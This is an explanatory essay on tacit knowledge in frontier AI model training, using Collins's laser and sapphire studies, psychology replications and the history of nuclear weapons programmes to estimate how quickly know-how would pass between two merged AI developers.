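# Tacit knowledge in frontier AI training and how fast it passes between teams

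## What tacit knowledge is and where it enters model training

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down, and in some cases cannot. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell", and gave the example of a cyclist who stays upright without knowing how. Historians and sociologists of science have since used the concept to explain why techniques often spread more slowly than the papers that describe them. Training a leading AI model appears to be such a technique, because developers depend not only on code, data and written settings but also on staff whose skills and judgements no document fully records.

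Suppose two rival AI developers merged and shared all their files, including source code, training data and the results of past experiments. What would each team still not know how to do?

Explicit knowledge is set out in words, numbers, diagrams or code, so others can copy it without the author's help. Secret knowledge is what its holders deliberately keep from outsiders, whether or not they have written it down. A file of training settings on a company's private servers is both explicit and secret, but it stops being secret to a new colleague who gets the password. Know-how is everything a team must know to train a model well, whether explicit, secret or tacit.

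*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) borrows Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This covers both knowledge that could easily be written down but hasn't been, and knowledge that is much harder to put in a manual, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Carrigan gives an example of the first kind, in which Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information, but their centrifuges kept destroying themselves. Technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. The engineers lost a number of centrifuges and, Carrigan guesses, weeks of work before finding the cause, which one line in an assembly manual would have prevented.

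Polanyi explained the harder cases by arguing that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on the parts without focusing on them. A player who looks at the bat, for example, misses the ball. He also argued that people can teach a skill without being able to say all they know about it. Teaching works, in his view, only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not say. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but still have to learn at the bedside what those symptoms look like.

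To estimate a merged team's delay, it is useful to distinguish gaps that a competent engineer can close in an afternoon by asking a colleague from gaps that take months of practice. Polanyi also argued that all knowledge rests on tacit understanding, since even a definition needs a reader who grasps it. That may be right, but it does not help with the estimate.

A merger ends secrecy between the teams immediately, or as soon as the law permits, but it does not make their tacit knowledge explicit. The law already treats secrets and tacit knowledge differently. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that non-disclosure agreements and trade secret law can restrict specific information but leave employees free to take general skill and experience to a new employer. Rivals that have hired from each other for years would therefore already have some of each other's tacit knowledge when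 they merge.

Companies have trouble spreading good practices between departments even when the departments keep no secrets from each other. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on fitting AI agents to the habits of particular firms, summarises work by Szulanski, who found that often it was unclear which part of a practice produced the result, or the receiving unit knew too little to absorb it. Strained relations between the units also got in the way. Lack of motivation was not the main obstacle. Uncertainty about causes seems especially likely in model training, where a team may have changed a dozen things between a poor model and a good one. According to *Hivemind* (2026), which proposes an AI system for sharing workplace knowledge, technical staff also never write down things such as the reasons behind design decisions and their memory of past failures, partly because they are busy and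 partly because they do not know who could use them. A merger could fix a fair amount of that by bringing the people who have this knowledge together with those who could use it.

### What happens in a training run

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is one of the fullest public descriptions of how a language model is trained. It covers how the company, which releases open models, built SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Frontier models are far larger, and their makers publish much less about them. The stages of training are broadly the same, but the balance between knowledge recorded in files and knowledge held by people may differ.

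The work starts with data. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and SmolLM3 was trained on 11 trillion of them. The data mixture is easy to write down. For its test runs on architecture, the team used 70% educational web pages, 20% computer code and 10% mathematics, and those weights are in a short settings file. The reasons for the weights, and the mixtures that somebody tried and dropped, are more likely to be in someone's memory. They are also hard to work out by reasoning alone. For example, Hugging Face reports that adding scientific papers can make small models worse, even though such papers look like ideal training material.

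Because intuition fails so often, teams run ablations, smaller experiments that change one ingredient to see whether it helps. For the SmolLM3 ablations, the team trained the full model of 3 billion parameters, but on 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion. For most of the architectural choices the playbook discusses, the team used a smaller standard ablation, which trains a model of 1 billion parameters for about a day and a half on eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. The team ran more than a hundred ablations while developing SmolLM3. Their results are explicit, and a merged partner could read them on the first day, but deciding which experiments to run and when to believe them takes judgement. According to the playbook, a change that hurts a small model is safe to discard, while one that helps needs testing on "a reasonable number of tokens" before anyone trusts it at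 full scale. It gives no general figure for what is reasonable. Even the explicit part has gaps. The text describes the standard ablation as 45 billion tokens long, while the settings file printed beside it is annotated for 30 billion. Someone on the team could quickly clear that up, but an outsider has to work out from the stated chip speed that 45 billion is probably right.

The ablations inform the choice of architecture, meaning the model's internal layout, and of hyperparameters, the settings that a team fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. All of these are numbers in a file, and developers of open models publish many of them. New projects usually start from somebody else's proven design, as the Chinese developer of Kimi K2 did with DeepSeek-V3. A team that does this inherits the results of thousands of earlier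 experiments without having to understand them. It needs experienced people when it wants to depart from the inherited design, because the settings interact and it can't test every combination.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers have to divide the work. They can give each GPU a copy of the model and different data, cut individual layers across several GPUs, or place successive layers on different GPUs. They can record the chosen division in three numbers, but recognising that it has gone wrong is harder, because a fault may degrade the model without stopping the run. The SmolLM3 team met such a bug. Published code does not remove the difficulty. The core of Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, is public, but it has about 93,000 lines, and Hugging Face rates the framework hard for beginners.

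Pretraining comes next. It is the first and usually largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Staff watch the loss, a running measure of the model's prediction error, which should fall over time. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, gives the example of Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which was trained on 30 trillion tokens using 8,192 GPUs over months. The loss curve is seldom smooth. It can have spikes, which are sudden rises in the error that may recover on their own or ruin the run. Software records every point of the curve, but people who have seen similar spikes before have usually decided whether to wait or intervene. According to Arize, developers almost always smooth the curve before showing it to outsiders, so a newcomer who has read only published reports has seen few unsmoothed curves.

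If the team intervenes, it can go back to a checkpoint, a file that stores the model's state from earlier in the run, but somebody has to decide how far back to go and what to change before restarting, while the chips sit idle. The SmolLM3 team restarted its main run after 1 trillion tokens, about 9% of the way through. That restart and the debugging around it used 46,080 GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), and ablations used another 115,200, against 276,480 for the main run. So for every GPU-hour of the main run, the team used more than half a GPU-hour finding out what to do or repairing what had gone wrong. Most of those extra hours produced test results, which can pass to another team as files, so the ratio does not measure how much of the work was tacit.

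Post-training turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant, reasoner or agent, typically with example answers and feedback on the model's own attempts. The examples and the order of the steps are explicit, but the knowledge used to judge whether the model's behaviour has really improved, or only its test results, is much less explicit. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* reports that the team behind Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, worked on it from mid-July to 21 November 2024. The team already knew the method from two earlier versions, so little of those four months went on learning it.

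All of this work involves evaluation. The tests and scoring code are stored in files, but people learn which scores to distrust by being misled. For example, a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on general web pages because the text is easier to predict, but it isn't necessarily more capable. The SmolLM3 team dropped one common benchmark because they considered it too noisy, and they advise reading some of the model's answers by hand in case the scoring code has extracted the wrong part.

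The division between knowledge that can be stored in files and knowledge that only people hold changes over time. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine, and users now only need to learn how to use the machine. AI may be making a similar change in AI research. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) shows that language models can infer some of an expert's unstated knowledge from the expert's decisions and put it into words for novices. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), several teams at the company held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 as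 coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them.

The change varies by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents at OpenAI completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Watching the loss therefore already depends less on experienced staff than it did. People at OpenAI still decide which ideas to pursue and whether to scale up a system, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of its agents' output. If that holds at other developers, the remaining tacit knowledge is increasingly about choosing what to try.

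### How researchers infer what nobody wrote down

Nobody can measure unwritten knowledge directly, but one approach is to watch experts make good judgements and then ask them what rule they used. Polanyi cites a laboratory version by the psychologists Lazarus and McLeary, who flashed nonsense syllables at their subjects and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock correctly, but when asked which syllables came before it, they named the wrong ones. The experiment is persuasive because the researchers knew the right answer and could check both the subjects' predictions and their explanations. An observer in an AI company rarely knows the right answer. An engineer who cannot explain a decision may have tacit knowledge, may not have had time to think about the question, or may have been lucky.

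The other approach is to see whether outsiders can copy a result from documents alone. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but builders elsewhere often failed until one of Lawrence's students joined them. Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist in Washington, brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. Dennis takes this as evidence that the students knew something the papers left out, which seems right.

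In most cases, it is harder to tell whether a copy failed for lack of tacit knowledge. A copier may lack money, chips or data, or may not want the result badly enough to keep going, and from outside any of these can look like missing skill. The groups that tried to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, differed from OpenAI in several of these ways. The cause can be unclear even when the copier has all the explicit knowledge. When the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had all of Los Alamos's explicit knowledge, but their first two tests failed. Dennis attributes this partly to missing tacit knowledge, but also notes that the newcomers were attempting completely different designs with novel materials. Experienced designers might have failed at those too.

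A successful copy is also ambiguous, because the copiers may have brought relevant skills of their own. The builders of the first atomic bomb had no experience with bombs, but they drew on skills from experimental physics, chemistry and even amateur radio. A strong AI team that rebuilds a rival's model from a paper likewise draws on years of its own practice, so its success is little evidence of how a novice would do. It is better evidence of how a merger of rivals would go, since both sides have that practice. The cleanest evidence would come from copiers with similar equipment and motivation, only some of whom had spent time with a person who had already done the job. Harry Collins came close to finding such a group in the early 1970s, among physicists trying to build a new kind of laser.

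## Fieldwork on scientists copying lasers and sapphire measurements

The device was the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser, which produces a powerful infrared beam from carbon dioxide. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the gas pressure. A gas laser needs an even electrical discharge, but above a very low pressure the current tends to jump across the gas in an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) calls Origin, avoided this by sending the current across the tube instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. Origin had a working laser early in 1968 and a more sophisticated one by that autumn, but both stayed classified until 1970.

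Anyone who had already built a TEA laser could build the simplest version in a few days. A later version, the double discharge laser, might take several weeks because some parts were hard to machine. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that a laser laboratory would own anyway. Lack of money or equipment is therefore an unlikely explanation for a laboratory's failure to build one, though it is usually a plausible explanation for a failure to copy a large AI model.

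In the summer of 1971 Collins, then a graduate student in sociology, set out to find every British laboratory that had built a TEA laser or was trying to. He used snowball sampling, asking at each laboratory for the names of others, and found two government laboratories and five university departments. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through grant applications and searched for papers citing the original articles. The questionnaire turned up three of the seven laboratories, the grant applications four and the citation search only one. None of these methods turned up a new laboratory.

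Collins interviewed people at all seven laboratories, and later at the five in North America from which the technique had reached Britain. It was unusually easy to tell whether the knowledge had passed, because a TEA laser either works or doesn't. Several people he spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had a working laser. Collins's diagram of the main transfers has twelve links. Four involved someone moving for a longer period, as a visiting fellow, a student on placement or a temporary member of staff. The other eight involved only visits and telephone calls.

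Collins also heard of two attempts to learn to build the laser from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. If the same is true of model training, a merged team can't leave the teaching to managers or technical writers who know the partner's methods only from its files.

### Why the copies failed

Some of the missing details were small. A member of Origin looked at another laboratory's laser and saw, thanks to earlier experience, that it worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which builders at the time thought was insignificant. Inductance is a circuit's opposition to sudden changes in current, so it matters in a device that depends on very short pulses. Collins described a similar problem with the wiring in a Physics Today interview, *Q&A* (2021). Builders who had visited a working laser made a complicated metal frame to hold a heavy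 capacitor close to the top electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench, as most people would, and their lasers didn't work because the lead to the electrode was too long and its inductance too high. One sentence would have prevented this, as with the Iranian centrifuges, but until somebody knew that the length of the lead mattered, the safest course was to copy the frame.

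In another case, a laboratory found the electrodes for a double discharge laser impossible to make because it tried to machine them too precisely. The source laboratory had supplied equations for their shape and had given the impression that the machining must be very accurate. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had shaped the electrodes roughly with templates and a file, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that collaboration would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, about as much as the equipment for a whole laser could cost. The equations were explicit knowledge and apparently correct, but the first laboratory had no sense of how little precision they required.

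Even willing experts could not have explained everything. The developers of the double discharge laser were trying to improve the earlier design when they replaced a row of pins with fins and added trigger wires to disturb the electric field. They found that the discharge improved, but not for the reasons they had in mind. One builder told Collins that he had four theories of how these lasers worked "which contradict each other". Builders in that position can pass on a working design, but they can't tell a copier which features are safe to change.

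For the same reason, attempts that followed a visit often failed, and the builders then went back or telephoned. One British group, which had started too late to be in the sample, built what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up. *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), a conversation published decades later, gives a tidier account, in which everybody with a working laser had spent time with someone who had one, and everybody whose laser didn't work had not. Collins called this "a very clean result". The 1974 paper supports the first half of that account better than the second. Contact with a successful builder seems to have been necessary at that stage, but builders often needed more than one attempt even with it.

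### What rivals kept back

Collins had never heard of tacit knowledge when he wrote up the laser study. According to Fetz and Collins, he added the term after a referee suggested it. The study also describes a good deal of deliberate withholding, so it is hard to tell how many failures came from secrecy and how many from knowledge that nobody had put into words. The early journal articles were mainly meant to establish who had been first, and builders who failed using only those articles lacked some information that had been kept secret. A member of Origin told Collins that scientists publish enough to prove they have built a device but hold back what a reader would need to build another.

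Nobody reported being refused a laboratory visit, and nearly all the laboratories told Collins at first that they were open to anyone. But some showed visitors only part of the equipment. Others answered every question but volunteered nothing, and admitted this only when Collins pressed them on technical details. One scientist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The tactic works because a newcomer doesn't know what to ask. It also means the visitor can't tell whether an expert is hiding something or just hasn't thought to mention it.

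Partial answers were a symptom of a wider reluctance to cooperate. The six British laboratories other than the most advanced one formed fifteen possible pairs, and in eight of those pairs the laboratories had not heard of each other's work on the laser. Some learned of the others from Collins during his interviews, but no new contacts followed. Later he deliberately told one laboratory about useful progress at another, and it still made no attempt to get in touch. He attributes most of this to competition. The universities competed for grants, and several feared that a larger laboratory would take their ideas and move faster. The links that did form usually came from older connections. Six of the twelve followed earlier exchanges of information about other equipment, and one existed because a member of the laboratory that was learning had been best man at the wedding of someone at the one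 it learned from.

The exception was a British defence laboratory that Collins calls Grimbledon. It was so far ahead of the universities that it had little to fear from helping them, and it became the main British source. But Grimbledon grew less accessible as the enquiries became a burden. The burden was heavier at Origin. One of the laser's inventors said that demands for lectures and conference appearances had halted his development programme for a full year, and calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement.

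If the two teams merged, they would lose much of their reason to give each other partial answers, since they would no longer be competing for customers or funds. They would also avoid most of the travelling. But they would have more teaching to do, and the people best able to teach are probably the ones the merged team most needs for its next model. Estimates of how long a merger takes should therefore include the work these people put off as well as the time their colleagues spend learning.

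### Matching a Russian measurement of sapphire

Collins later followed a case in which both sides wanted the transfer to succeed, so secrecy explains less of the delay. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported very high values for the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire crystals, up to 400 million at room temperature. Q measures how slowly a vibrating object comes to rest. It equals π × f × τ, where f is the frequency of the vibration and τ is the time its amplitude takes to fall to about 37% of the starting value. For a small crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second, a Q of 400 million means a τ of about 53 minutes. According to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), laboratories in the United States, Australia and Scotland had tried to match this result because gravitational-wave detectors needed mirrors made of a material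 with a very high Q. Before the summer of 1999, none had measured more than about 50 million.

The experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating with an electric field and uses a laser to time the decay. Energy can leak into the thread, the clamp that holds it or the remaining air, and any leak makes the crystal look worse than it is, so a low result could come from a poor crystal or from poor technique. Very few mistakes make the crystal look better.

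Tacit knowledge was only part of the reason for the long delay. Contact between Russian and Western physicists was limited during the Cold War and remained weak afterwards. Some Western scientists also doubted the results, or suspected that the Russians had special crystals from military work, and the Moscow group apparently did nothing to correct them.

In the summer of 1998 members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow, and shortly afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks, trying twenty ways of hanging it, but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they finally emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. He came back in the summer of 1999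 with another piece. The group spent 90 hours in the laboratory in a week, and in mid-June they measured a Q of more than 100 million, the first such measurement in the West. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford on American sapphire, with no Russian present.

About three weeks of working side by side, spread over roughly a year, let the Glasgow group reach 100 million when two decades of published results had not. The group lost some of that year to the unsuitable crystal. But 100 million was still well short of the best Moscow figure, so the group may have had more to learn.

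Much of what the Glasgow group learned from Checkhov made each attempt quicker. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before every run. He halved that time by accepting a poorer vacuum until the final measurement. He hung the crystal on a very short thread so that the thread was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He also used fine Chinese silk where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, and he greased it with lard or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method but found that it worked only for those with the right kind of skin.

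The Glasgow group also learned how long to persist. They used to accept a value if several runs in a morning agreed on it, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed such a result. The group's leader said that patience was the main thing they had learned.

### Five kinds of untransmitted knowledge

Collins used the case to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on in person but not through papers. (He later proposed three classes instead.) Concealed knowledge is what experts prefer not to tell, or what a journal has no room to print. Mismatched salience means that the expert and the learner pay attention to different things, so the expert doesn't realise what needs saying and the learner doesn't know what to ask. Ostensive knowledge is what people can convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel, but not with words, diagrams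 or photographs. Unrecognised knowledge is the things an expert does without realising that they matter, and a learner may pick them up without noticing. Uncognised knowledge is the kind that lets people speak their native language correctly without knowing how they do it, and they acquire it only by growing into a community.

Concealed knowledge is the easiest of these kinds for a merger to bring into the open. Much of it is secret in the sense used so far, and the rest is detail that people can record in a private notebook even if a journal has no room for it. Checkhov's shorter pumping time may have been such a detail, since few papers would report the vacuum used in trial runs. Staff could still give each other partial answers after a merger if the two sides still saw each other as rivals.

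Access to a partner's files helps much less with mismatched salience. The Moscow group's book, published in English in 1985, contains a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread and says that a film of fat, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal. The Glasgow group used a laboratory grease and long threads until they worked with Checkhov. Collins points out that a reader could easily take the diagram as schematic. Engineers who receive thousands of a partner's settings files have the same problem on a larger scale, because the files seldom show which settings matter and which somebody picked at random. They need to watch the other team work, or at least keep asking why it chose those settings. A merger makes that possible, but it still takes time.

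The grease is also Collins's clearest case of ostensive knowledge. Too much grease let the crystal wobble, too little could make the thread stick and slip, and there are no words for the right amount. One Glasgow physicist judged it by the look of the band the thread left on the crystal. Model training probably has less of this kind of knowledge. Engineers would usually point at something on a screen, such as an odd shape in a loss curve, and colleagues can see that from another city or in a recording. People may still have to sit together for a while to learn which shapes to worry about.

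Unrecognised knowledge may pass more easily between software teams than between laboratories. A laser builder who copied the metal frame got the short lead without knowing that it mattered. A team that takes over a partner's whole code base likewise gets choices whose importance neither side has noticed. Those choices could be lost if the merged team combines the two code bases, or rewrites one of them, and somebody deletes a line that looked pointless. Collins's studies don't indicate how often that would happen.

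Uncognised knowledge should hardly matter when rival AI developers merge. Collins found none passing between the Moscow and Glasgow groups, because both already shared what he calls the language of science. Two leading AI developers have at least as much in common.

Collins also argues that a copier needs to know that the result is real and how hard it is to get. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow group trusted the Russian results without having seen a high measurement, and that trust kept them going through months of failure. A merged partner could confirm the result more easily, since the other team's model already exists and anyone can test it. The difficulty of getting a result is harder to see from outside. Collins suggests that scientists publish it as a number, and makes up an example in which the first success took 17 months and around 165 runs, while later ones took about seven.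 Hugging Face's count of more than a hundred ablations for SmolLM3 is roughly such a figure, and any developer could easily keep one.

### How far the findings carry over

Collins studied seven British laboratories for the laser case and mainly a single pair of groups for the sapphire case. He says the laser was probably "untypically suitable" for his argument, because the field was so new that the physicists had learned little of the necessary skill during their training, and because experimental skill is visible in objects. The laser was also small enough for several to fit in one room. A large AI model needs many kinds of specialist, so its makers also depend on knowing how to work and bargain with specialists whose skills they don't share. The sociologist Benjamin Sims calls this transactional knowledge, and the laser study covers little of it.

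The finding that nobody succeeded from written sources is also limited to the articles available at the time. In a footnote, Collins describes a new article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* that was far more detailed than the earlier ones, with scale drawings, coordinates, photographs, instructions for making a special cutting tool and the manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory was trying to build a laser from it. Its staff began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct, and after the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to have another firm machine them. Collins did not yet know whether the laser would work. The call suggests that even a very good article left questions open, but the staff could ask them by telephone, which takes much less effort than a placement at the source laboratory.

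By 1974 some of this knowledge was evidently easier to collect. The physicist who built the laser described in *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system* (Maggs, 1976) at Essex University recalls trying to bring together everything then known about TEA laser design. He had already spent three years there as a research student, so he was not a newcomer working from papers. Still, builders no longer had to rediscover each detail. Frontier AI may go through the same change more slowly, or never complete it, because developers keep changing their methods before anyone fully understands them.

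Strong teams can sometimes work out a technique without learning it from another team. Grimbledon and a French laboratory built a double discharge laser no more than six months after Origin, though they seem not to have thought of the simpler design. In July 1999, weeks after Glasgow's success, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently matched the Russian sapphire results using tungsten wire. A merged AI team could likewise reinvent a method it failed to learn from its partner, so the time reinvention would take is a rough upper limit on the delay.

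*Replication After Collins* (Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of whether Collins's findings hold outside physics. The team followed 16 projects that Dutch funders had paid psychologists to carry out, each repeating a well-known study as exactly as possible. They interviewed the leaders of all 16 and about 20 other researchers, and observed the work in six. Many of the researchers had expected to follow the original instructions like a recipe, but the instructions were often vague, and many teams had to ask the original researchers what they had meant. New staff learned by example. One assistant, who had to act coldly enough to put participants under stress, learned how by copying her supervisor and practising. The supervisor also liked trainees to go through the procedure as participants first, so that they knew how it felt.

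The case closest to model training involved data analysis. A researcher whose team was repeating a brain-scanning study told Brenninkmeijer and colleagues that the original paper was good and detailed, but that her team could not have reproduced the analysis at all without talking to the paper's authors. Newer protocols written specifically for others to follow also had gaps. The manager of a laboratory that took part in several joint replications regularly wrote to the authors for clarification, and once went through the protocol with them in a video meeting. These gaps seem to have been fairly easy to close once the authors were willing to answer questions, and after a merger the authors would be colleagues.

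A wider comparison supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* uses data from a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, after rating how much expertise each one required. Most repeats of the experiments rated moderate or higher found an effect close to zero, although the original results looked much like those of the easier studies. Missing skill could explain this, even though many of the original authors had helped design the repeats, but the demanding experiments may also have been wrong more often in the first place. Psychologists have no test as clear as a laser beam making the wall smoke, so they can't easily tell a bad copy from a false original. A merged AI team can more easily check its work by testing whether its own attempt performs as well as the partner's finished model.

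## The history of copying nuclear weapons programmes

A nuclear test, like a laser beam, shows clearly whether the device works. Nuclear weapons programmes are also closer in size to frontier AI developers than Collins's laboratories were, since they employ hundreds or thousands of people in many specialties. Several countries have tried to build a bomb since the United States did so in 1945, some with a great deal of help and some with almost none, and historians know roughly how long each took.

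The best-known study of this record is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) by MacKenzie and Spinardi, the sociologists whose definition of tacit knowledge Carrigan borrowed. They argued that weapons design depends on skills that people learn from each other and by testing. If design work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the people with those skills would die without passing them on. Nuclear weapons would then, in an important but qualified sense, be uninvented. Later engineers could still build them, but they would have to reinvent much of the work even if they had all the documents. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, has since made the loss of tacit knowledge part of a framework for permanently dismantling weapons programmes.

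The full argument, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, uses evidence from the history of wartime Los Alamos, interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories, and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries.

The physicists who planned Los Alamos greatly underestimated the job. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, wrote in May 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, had room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000. Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site and some from gaps in the physics, but many of the hardest problems were in engineering, which the physicists had expected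 to be simple. Because Los Alamos was inventing the bomb, its history doesn't show how long a copy should take, but it suggests that experts are poor at estimating work outside their own specialty. People planning a merger of AI teams could easily make the same mistake.

### What weapons designers learned by experience

By the late 1980s, American designers used computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines that contained much of what earlier designers had learned. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs still left out important physics, and that a prediction within 25% of the measured result was pretty good. They relied on judgement to decide which parts of a calculation to trust. One designer had tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook but failed because, he said, it was "too dynamic".

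New designers acquired judgement by working with senior colleagues and comparing their predictions with test results. A recruit with a suitable background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Dennis also gives about ten years. Estimates of the number of fully experienced designers in the country ranged from about 50 to 70. These training times are for newcomers, so they are weak evidence of how long an experienced Los Alamos designer would have needed to become useful at Livermore, which is closer to what a merger would require.

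The designers had a reason to stress judgement. Many of them opposed the ban on nuclear testing that governments were considering, and a ban would look more dangerous if computers could not replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban also thought judgement mattered. The laboratories' computing specialists did not claim that their programs were enough, although they might have liked to.

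A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that simpler weapons leave more room for error. Frontier AI models are probably more like the sophisticated weapons, because their developers are trying to get as much as possible out of limited computing power.

### The Soviet and British copies

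In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb, as Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument. Later that year the documents reached Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team. The team was already working on its own design but decided it would be safer to copy the American one. The Soviet Union tested the copy in 1949. Although Stalin had given the project top priority, it took about four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original.

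Khariton later said that Soviet scientists and engineers had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. He first named 70 people he wanted for the design centre. Someone asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The scientists also knew little about mass production, so in 1948 the project brought in General N. L. Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, to run the engineering. Some of the repeated work would have been sensible anyway, since stolen papers may contain accidental or deliberate errors and the Soviet team could not check with the Americans.

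Britain had people from Los Alamos as well as information. More than twenty British scientists had worked there, in many of its divisions, and a few had played central roles. But the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the collaboration, and the British had agreed to leave their written records behind. So they compiled a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Klaus Fuchs was especially helpful because he remembered the work unusually well from reporting it to the Soviet Union and, unlike his colleagues, had taken some papers with him.

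Their hope was largely disappointed. Planners in 1944 had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the British programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The project took five years, from 1947 to 1952, and the team solved some serious problems only at the last minute. The result was also not an exact copy, because William Penney, who led the project, changed the design in 1950 over a safety concern, and the team changed it again in 1951.

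According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the British veterans could list the parts of the bomb and explain its principle, but often did not know how to make the parts. They had been less than 1% of the technical staff at Los Alamos and had seen only some of the work. An AI company that hires a few of a rival's researchers may get a similarly partial view. In a merger it would get nearly everyone, including the people who know how to do the jobs that the senior researchers never did themselves.

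MacKenzie and Spinardi also collected dates for other countries. The table shows the five that had tested both atomic and hydrogen bombs by the time they wrote.

| Country | Atomic project | Years to first test | Had staff from an earlier programme | Tried to copy a design | Further years to hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | 3 | No | No | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | 4 | No | Yes | 4 |
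| United Kingdom | 1947–1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| France | 1955–1960 | 5 | No | No | 8 |
| China | about 1955–1964 | about 9 | No | No | 3 |

Britain had veterans of Los Alamos but took as long to build a bomb as France, which had none working on weapons design. France began eight years later, when more information was public and Britain had shown that a country other than a superpower could succeed, so the similar times may not mean that the veterans' experience was worth little. The Soviet Union helped China with reactors and training, but Chinese staff recalled the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks" who read but did not speak. Contact with experts did not guarantee that they would teach, as was also true of the laser builders who answered every question but volunteered nothing.

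For the hydrogen bomb, three of the four later countries took less time than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge may matter less for this step. The later teams also knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, while doubts about it had delayed the Americans. Another possible reason is that each team had already built an atomic bomb and learned to work together. Two merged AI developers would also have this kind of experience, so their position is more like that of a country moving from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb.

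### What else slowed these programmes

All these figures include the time needed to produce nuclear material, which usually took far more people and money than weapons design. The workforce that built the American reactors at Hanford peaked at 45,000. The Soviet Union had to build the same industry in a country devastated by war. Britain devoted fewer resources to producing material, and other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff. The British team also had to repeat experiments because the numerical results were still at Los Alamos, a problem that a merged AI team would not have.

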